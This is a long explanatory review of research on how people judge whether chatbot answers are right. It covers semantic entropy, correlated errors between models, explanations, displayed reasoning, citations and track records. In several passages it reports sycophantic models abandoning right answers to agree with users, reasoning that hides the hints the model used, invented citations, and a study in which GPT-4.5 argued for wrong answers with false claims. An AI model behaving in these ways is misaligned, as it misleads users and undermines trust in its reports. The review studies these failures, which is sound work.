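Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants adopted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. So some people noticed the contradictions and rejected the answers because of them, but most still accepted the answers. The researchers did not add or remove contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

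None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, but neither did 9 of the 12 for wrong answers. If these proportions were typical, a contradiction would be strong evidence that an answer was wrong, but its absence would be only weak evidence that the answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Contradictions may be even less common in ordinary mistakes, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for a wrong answer, which could produce more of them.

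Noticing a contradiction doesn't always lead people to the right answer, because it reveals an error without showing how to correct it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistent explanations lowered participants' average confidence in their own answers from 5.24 to 4.68 and their average rating of Theta's justification from 5.42 to 4.20, but their accuracy did not reliably change.

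### Asking the same question again

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, following the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can produce different answers. Almost every attempt will produce the same answer if the model gives it nearly all the probability, but attempts will vary if several answers are about equally probable. Variation therefore suggests that the model has little basis for choosing one answer over another.

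Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a test. They wanted to detect "confabulations", which are errors that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D. The test has three steps:

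1. Ask the model the same question several times. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a specialised program can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is called semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

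Here pₖ is the probability of group k. When the model's internal probabilities are unavailable, pₖ can be the share of answers in that group. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.33 if they split nine to one, 1.03 if they split five, three and two, and a maximum of 2.30 if they all differ in meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUC for identifying wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated every difference in wording as a different answer. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old.

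For longer texts, the researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then checked whether new answers to those questions agreed. This way, a model isn't counted as uncertain because it mentions someone's family first in one version and their profession first in another.

Grouping errors can make the method wrongly flag a confabulation, as it did when it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method, kernel language entropy, that handles such cases by degree. It links two answers more strongly if each implies the other than if only one does, as with these dates, where the full date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the full date.

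Other successors try to reduce the computation required. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer, while "semantic entropy probes" estimate it from the model's internal activity during one pass. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares numerical representations of the answers' meaning instead of testing whether the answers imply each other. These methods improve the measurement of variation between answers, but an error that the model repeats every time produces no variation.

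### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy misses errors a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from four models and separated those that the model repeated in all 15 further attempts from those that varied. Semantic entropy distinguished the varying errors from right answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUC for the repeated errors was only 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse.

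Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the same question was asked again, but about as many, or slightly more, that repeated. If this continues, repeated errors will make up a growing share of all errors, and asking again will catch a smaller share.

Giving the same answer most of the time can also be weak evidence that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Ding's figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for this level of agreement. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was less consistent but slightly more accurate, the ratio was about 1.6.

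Some of this consistency came from the position of the options rather than the science. The models chose option D less often than the others whatever it contained, and in a small test, shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%. Ding also notes that a few questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make the models look worse than they were.

Unlike many newer models, GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the larger model, the likelihood rose from 30% to 49% on one set of mathematics problems. But reasoning also made the models more accurate. Averaged across the tests, the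 share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%. Users of a reasoning model should therefore meet fewer errors, but asking again may reveal a smaller share of those that remain.

A small test of newer models supports the same conclusion. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then generated three more answers to each question. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors all three times, and Claude repeated two of its eight. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than repetition did, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors, but for some models, stated confidence may be a better guide to whether an answer is right than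 three extra answers.

Most chatbots show one answer, so an arbitrary guess looks the same as an answer the model would give every time. Users can check by asking again in a new conversation. Asking again in the same conversation is a weaker test because the earlier answer influences the next one.

People who do see repeated answers may trust their agreement too much. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), five participants used chatbot interfaces to find out whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. One said that if the main point stayed the same every time, they would take it as correct and "wouldn't even check Google". But ten answers from one model all come from the same parameters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers who hadn't spoken to each other.

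### Consistent wording

A model can also describe the same evidence in the same words every time, even if those words reflect the evidence poorly. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this with nine models, most of them small. Each prompt contained 100 numbers representing a forecasting system's estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

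The researchers knew the right order because they had generated the numbers themselves. They combined ten levels of likelihood with ten levels of certainty, placed these in six contexts, and repeated each prompt ten times at each of ten randomness settings. The consistency score was the share of pairs of repetitions in which the model chose the same phrase. The calibration score measured whether the model used stronger phrases for higher numbers, and penalized it for leaving phrases unused. Unlike most calibration scores, it did not compare confidence with accuracy.

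OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a perfect consistency score of 1.0 on both tasks. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and the lowest, Gemma3-4B, scored 0.07. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however tightly the numbers clustered. Calculating the relevant statistics for them didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

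The certainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are, because even the least certain forecasts were fairly precise. For an event with a chance of about 45%, the numbers typically varied by about 7 percentage points in the least certain forecasts and by less than 2 in the most certain. Someone could reasonably call both "somewhat certain". When the researchers scored the models by how much the numbers varied, GPT-5.4's certainty score rose to 0.57. The study didn't test factual answers, but it shows why consistent wording is weak evidence that a model has distinguished a solid estimate from a shaky one.

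### Keeping to an answer under challenge

A person who knows why an answer is right can usually defend it, while someone who guessed has less reason to stick to their answer. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models changed their answers when users challenged them. But a model may also change its answer because training has rewarded agreement, in which case it will abandon right answers too.

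Suppose a model withdraws 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones when a user objects. Keeping to an answer then has a likelihood ratio of 2 (80% divided by 40%), so an objection is a useful test. If a more sycophantic model withdraws 85% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, a withdrawal is almost uninformative. If a developer trains a model never to back down, keeping to an answer is similarly uninformative. These numbers are invented, but they show that a user needs to know how a particular model responds to objections before treating its response as evidence.

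Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then retried the questions with follow-up prompts, which could include telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for greater confidence was seeing ChatGPT repeat itself.

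### Agreement between models

Asking a different model seems more like asking a second person, since companies train their models separately. But the models learn from much of the same text, and developers use similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The two best models available may therefore give less independent advice than their different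 names suggest.

That 60% is a rate of matching answers, not a correlation of 0.6. Kim and colleagues measured correlation directly in another task, where 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. After accounting for company and accuracy, the typical correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. This may be too high, because error was measured as the gap between a model's rating and a human's, so an odd human rating would add the same amount to every model's error.

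The correlation between errors, r, determines how much a group of n sources is worth. If their errors are independent, averaging n estimates divides the variance of the error by n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of what it was for one source. The group is therefore worth as much as this number of independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

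| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Ten witnesses whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent witnesses. Adding more witnesses hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

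*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

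Unanimity was still useful, since the nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed. Kohli's figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, higher than for most of the cues discussed so far. But nine independent judges would almost never be unanimous and wrong, and these models were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 items.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 model-based judges of product labels. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, so the whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, though it still outperformed every individual judge. Because errors were less correlated across families, adding a model from another company probably helps more than giving the same model a new prompt.

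The earlier example of two friends also applies to someone comparing two chatbots on a yes-or-no question. If each chatbot is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, this falls to 74%, little better than asking one of them. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the correlation. Disagreement is still as good a reason to check, but the chatbots disagree in only 17% of cases instead of 42%.

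Different models may err more independently on open questions, where there are many ways to be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the errors that one Qwen model repeated every time were also consistent errors for a larger Llama model. In a programming example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), a Qwen model wrote three programs with the same mistake, so their semantic entropy was zero. Adding programs from other models revealed disagreement. A second model can therefore expose some errors that a user would never find by asking the first one again.

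## Reasons, visible reasoning and citations

When someone gives reasons for a claim, listeners can evaluate the reasons as well as the speaker. A confident tone doesn't give them anything similar to evaluate. Language models often explain their answers, and many also show step-by-step reasoning or cite sources, so readers seem well placed to check the answers.

### Why reasons are good evidence among people

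A neighbour might say that the bridge is closed because a lorry hit the railing this morning and the police are sending traffic through the village. The listener may know whether the bridge has a railing and whether the village has been busier than usual, so each detail is another chance to catch a lie. Inventing details that fit together and fit what the listener already knows is harder than remembering what happened.

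Good reasons are harder to produce for false claims than for true ones, and listeners can catch some of the bad ones, though they don't check everything. Psychologists call this selective assessment of speakers and claims "epistemic vigilance". According to Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, research on it suggests that how much people check depends on how useful checking is, how much effort it takes and what is at stake.

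A language model can write a tidy case for either side of a question in seconds, so good reasons are weaker evidence that its conclusion is true. As with fluent prose, a convincing argument is good evidence only if the model's arguments are noticeably worse when its conclusions are wrong.

Readers can still test the argument themselves. They can spot a faulty step in its logic from the text alone, but they have to look up a statistic to tell whether it is true.

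### Explanations for wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection that people wrote to fool others. Each participant judged 20 claims, half true, with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrote explanations based on Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

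The table shows how often participants were right, split by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right or wrong about the claim. The same split is used for groups that never saw that explanation.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
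| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with an explanation were right 74% of the time, about the same as people with passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help. They would have done slightly better overall by always adopting ChatGPT's verdict, so reading its reasons didn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones well enough to improve on it.

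When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself, which a reader can notice without outside knowledge. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx.

False facts were harder to catch. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. When asked to argue for and against it, ChatGPT wrote in one argument that Torre ranked third and in the other that he ranked fifth. Fifth was correct, but nothing in the arguments showed this.

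When the researchers told ChatGPT to argue both sides of a claim, it sometimes called the claim true even where it was supposed to explain why the claim was false. Participants sensibly took the agreement between the two arguments as a clue. A newer model that follows such instructions more reliably might remove this clue.

Showing people both sides raised their accuracy by 21 points where the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right. The gain and the loss cancel out when 60% of the ordinary explanations are right (14 × 0.6 = 21 × 0.4). Above that share, people would make fewer mistakes with one-sided explanations, if the effects stayed the same for a more accurate model. The threshold is rough because each group had only 16 people, but arguing both sides seems most useful on questions where a model is often wrong.

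### Does a more persuasive explanation help?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of predictions rather than of factual answers. Its 320 participants read descriptions of real people and judged either whether an adult's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

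Participants judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. None of the explanations detectably changed their accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often than predictions alone did. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme style had less influence, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

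When a model is usually right, accepting more of its answers, right and wrong alike, should improve accuracy, as in the earlier example of smooth and clumsy prose. Accuracy didn't improve here, and an exploratory analysis suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and when people also saw explanations, much of their extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

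The researchers did not originally plan this analysis, so it needs confirming. Still, the main result agrees with what Si and colleagues found with an older model and a different task, and with the experiment on Theta, the fictional assistant.

### Reasoning that the reader can see

A reasoning model's written working is usually called its chain of thought. It may contain false starts and doubts, so it could be more useful as a warning that the answer may be wrong than an explanation written afterwards to justify that answer. However, many users see only a summary of it, or a label such as "planning".

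Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared these displays in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most couldn't solve the problems but had enough background to follow them. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

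| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

The paper's table doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that raw reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are right. Raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Only the one-sided reasons increased acceptance of both, and the increase for wrong answers was small. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The clearest result is that people didn't do very well with any of the displays. Even with the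 best ones, they accepted about half of the wrong answers.

Participants also rated whether each display helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the raw reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83% for one-sided reasons that a different model had written afterwards.

When people rated the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and when they didn't, 36%. The paper's figures imply that the answers were right about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. People thus treated a weak cue as a strong one. However, they rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

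### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether visible reasoning makes people neglect their own information. Their 752 participants predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates. For each one, they made a prediction alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then made a final prediction. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the model had ratings of education and experience. For the last 20, the participants also had a rating of personality fit, the most important of the three, and knew that the model didn't have it.

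| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gain from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People with the extra rating deferred to the model less, as they should, but they adjusted less when they could see the model's reasoning. The amount of reasoning made little difference, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that length affected confidence.

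Visible reasoning increased people's agreement with the model by about four points, so it influenced their judgment without overriding it. Part of the smaller accuracy gain may also have a harmless cause. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning had already improved accuracy modestly when people and the model had the same information, which left less room for improvement later.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, propose an explanation for this kind of deference. Text such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering the evidence" resembles a person thinking, so readers may credit the system with understanding. In this account, readers defer only if they also believe the system knows more or judges better than they do, since people don't defer to everyone who can think. Lack and colleagues describe an earlier medical study in which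 an AI's explanation conflicted with known facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how displayed reasoning affects people. They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. The experiments don't justify going that far, because the raw reasoning in the study by Palod and colleagues helped people recognise right answers. Hiding reasons would also hide the contradictions that alerted some of ChatGPT's readers. The argument is more convincing as a warning to people who can't follow the steps, because they get only the impression that someone has thought the matter through.

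### Does the reasoning reflect how the model reached its answer?

Researchers call displayed reasoning faithful if it reflects the information the model actually relied on. They often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably C. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is unfaithful. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known recent test of this kind. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites it among work showing that models frequently use a hint without mentioning it.

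Another method is to tamper with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

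The same paper also cites more encouraging evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A model can name a capital city without intermediate steps, for example, but may need them for a long calculation. *Lie to Me* reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, in a comparison that used only one type of hint and one set of questions. The displayed steps are therefore probably most informative about the model's process on hard problems, where readers are least able to check them.

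Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. Training doesn't guarantee validity either. As *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded the model for correct answers in the right format, whatever the reasoning contained. A model can therefore be rewarded for flawed steps if its final answer is correct.

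Readers who can check every step of a proof don't need to know how the model found it, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however it was found. Faithfulness matters more to readers who can't check the steps. Suppose a patient mentions preferring one of two drugs, and sycophancy leads the model to recommend that drug. If the displayed reasoning discusses only side effects, the patient may mistake the recommendation for an independent opinion.

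### What a citation shows

A citation lets readers verify facts that they can't check just by thinking about the argument. But an answer may refer to evidence without giving a source, name a source that doesn't exist, or link to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

Chatbots often refer to evidence without naming it. Biswas and Lin analysed 368,644 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In each exchange, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. A program found phrases invoking research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% included a web address. In a small check, the program was right about two-thirds of the time, so the share of answers it flagged correctly may be closer to 21%. The saved conversations may also lack some links that users saw. Even so, phrases such as "studies show" were almost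 unrelated to whether an answer included a web address.

Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which 4,927 American adults read answers on topics such as inflation and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. Adding references with links raised their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same whether the references were valid or were broken, wrong or invented.

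Li and Aral found the effect for three of the nine topics, including inflation and whether AI will replace jobs, but not for others such as gun control and vaccines. It was larger among people without a college degree. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but this didn't make them trust invalid references less.

The easiest thing to check about a source is usually whether it exists. Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had made up. A model that writes references from memory can produce a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist, though this is much less likely when a system searches the web and links to the pages it finds. An invented source is a good reason to distrust an answer, but a real source is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because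 the source may be about something else.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked how often real sources support the claims that cite them. They ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11% of them. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited page, and for another 7% the researchers found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve. Some of that 7% may have been supported by parts of a page their program couldn't read.

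The same paper mentions a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which the cited sources didn't fully support 50% to 90% of the statements. The two studies used different systems and standards, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. The 11% is a rate of unsupported claims, not false ones, because a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it, and the page itself can be wrong.

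Citing a reputable source does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page, but that a source's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it backed the claim. A reader who sees a link to a respected hospital's website therefore still doesn't know whether the linked page supports the claim.

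### How often readers open the sources

Few readers open the sources that an AI Overview cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no AI Overview. They were also more likely to end their browsing session when there was an AI Overview.

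Many of these searches were probably too trivial to need checking, and the study counted only the first three sources. But readers who check citations at anything like this rate would miss nearly all unsupported claims. At the rate Xu and colleagues found, about 110 of every 1,000 cited claims would be unsupported, and someone who checked 1% of the claims at random would check about one of those 110.

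Footnotes in books can be good evidence even though readers rarely check those either. A book has many readers, and a single reviewer who finds an invented source can damage the author's reputation, so the author has reason to be careful even if 99% of readers never look. A chatbot may write an answer for only one person. If that person doesn't open the source, probably nobody will, and an error in the claim is no more likely to be caught than if there were no link.

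Surveys give higher rates of checking because respondents report their habits. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify AI output. In another survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without checking it. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey of 192 people, some respondents adjusted their trust to the stakes. One would trust an answer fully "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct.

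People also question chatbots directly. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 28.7% of users' replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Questioning a chatbot is a much weaker check than opening a source, because the response comes from the same model that made the claim.

A model could prompt people to check by admitting doubt. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a small study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in Seoul in November 2025. Six people answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of the chatbot's answers began with "I'm not sure", and some came with a real but unrelated source. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% when it didn't. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16%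 of those with an unrelated one.

Sohn and colleagues also conclude that expressing doubt reduced adoption mainly when the source was unrelated, but the evidence for this is very thin. Doubt lowered adoption by 10 points with unrelated sources and by 6.7 points with matching ones, and the gap between those two effects is about two answers out of 60. The adoption rates are also hard to reconcile. If they are simple averages, people who didn't open the source adopted almost every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, even though they shouldn't have been able to tell the two apart.

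The participants' caution is also hard to treat as good judgment, because the researchers made half of the chatbot's answers correct whether or not the source matched. An unrelated source was therefore not evidence that the answer was wrong, and participants who rejected answers because of one would have rejected about as many right answers as wrong ones. In everyday use, a mismatch probably does predict errors to some extent, but it mainly shows that the reader still has to find the evidence elsewhere.

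Making sources easier to inspect may not be enough to change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a model's answers about research papers to their supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but the researchers detected no change in how much participants relied on the model.

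## Past accuracy and success on other tasks

A source's past accuracy is the most direct cue to its reliability. But people can use this cue only if they find out which answers were right, and it is a good guide to the next question only if that question resembles the earlier ones. Both conditions often fail with language models. Users may never learn whether an answer was right, and a model that solves a hard problem can fail at one that most people find easy.

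### Learning from an adviser's record

Even with feedback, a short record is weak evidence. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 80%. The better model will answer four questions in a row correctly 81% of the time, and the worse one 41% of the time, so four right answers favour the better model by a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Twenty right answers would raise the ratio to about 31, but few people are likely to check twenty of a chatbot's answers on one subject.

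People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which people guessed the years of historical events and received advice. They learned which advisers were better even though nobody told them the right years. A listener who doesn't know exactly when the US constitution was written can still tell that someone who dates it to 1450 is no authority.

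*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes that people check advice against the opinions they are sure of. Someone certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia will think less of an adviser who names Sydney. A disagreement about something the person only half remembers will lower their opinion of the adviser less.

This works if the person and the adviser make their mistakes independently. On a question with two possible answers, the share of cases in which they agree is then

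agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a is the person's accuracy and b is the adviser's. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser in 62% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 54%. If the person counts only opinions that are right 95% of the time, the gap widens to 77% against 59%. A person who is right half the time will agree with every adviser half the time, and learns nothing from it.

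Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea in three experiments with about 140 people. Participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, heard a virtual adviser's opinion, and could then revise their answer. About half got feedback after every trial. When the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants' own, advisers who were right 80% of the time influenced people more than those who were right 60% of the time, and the effect was not detectably smaller without feedback. But with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

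The researchers then created advisers who shared the participants' mistakes. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them 80% of the time as more competent than those who agreed 60% of the time. The advisers' actual accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it had a small effect on how far the advice moved participants' answers. Even participants who received feedback gave advisers some extra credit for agreeing with them.

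Language models are likely to share their users' popular misconceptions, and a sycophantic model also agrees with opinions that only the user holds. A model that repeated every opinion its user expressed would perfectly pass a test of whether it agrees with the user, whatever its accuracy. Users can reduce the problem by asking questions without revealing their opinions, but that doesn't help with misconceptions they share with the model.

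### Four conversations, with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues directly tested whether people learn how reliable a language model is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size is smoother. They got about half of the answers right.

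Each participant then discussed five of these questions with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, which gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose a final question that the participant had been very unsure about.

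The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer in the final conversation.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

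People who got feedback relied on the model much less if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on its influence.

Participants who learned that the model had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its next answer. On a two-option question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer. Few of these participants seem to have reasoned this way. However, they had been so unsure of their own answers that the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance.

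The result without feedback depends partly on the design. Jones and colleagues deliberately opened with four questions on which the participant had been very confident, but right on only two. Every adviser, whether always right or always wrong, therefore agreed with the participant on two of the four, so participants could not use the check that Pescetelli and Yeung describe to tell good advisers from bad ones. The experiment shows that nothing else in the conversations, such as weak arguments or implausible claims, taught people to rely less on the bad adviser.

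Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy on difficult subjects. When participants in a laboratory study were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. People may do somewhat better outside the laboratory, where their confident opinions are probably right more than half the time.

People also rarely get prompt and reliable feedback in everyday life. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, that a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and that some historical and personal questions never get a clear answer.

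### Conversation compared with a bare hint

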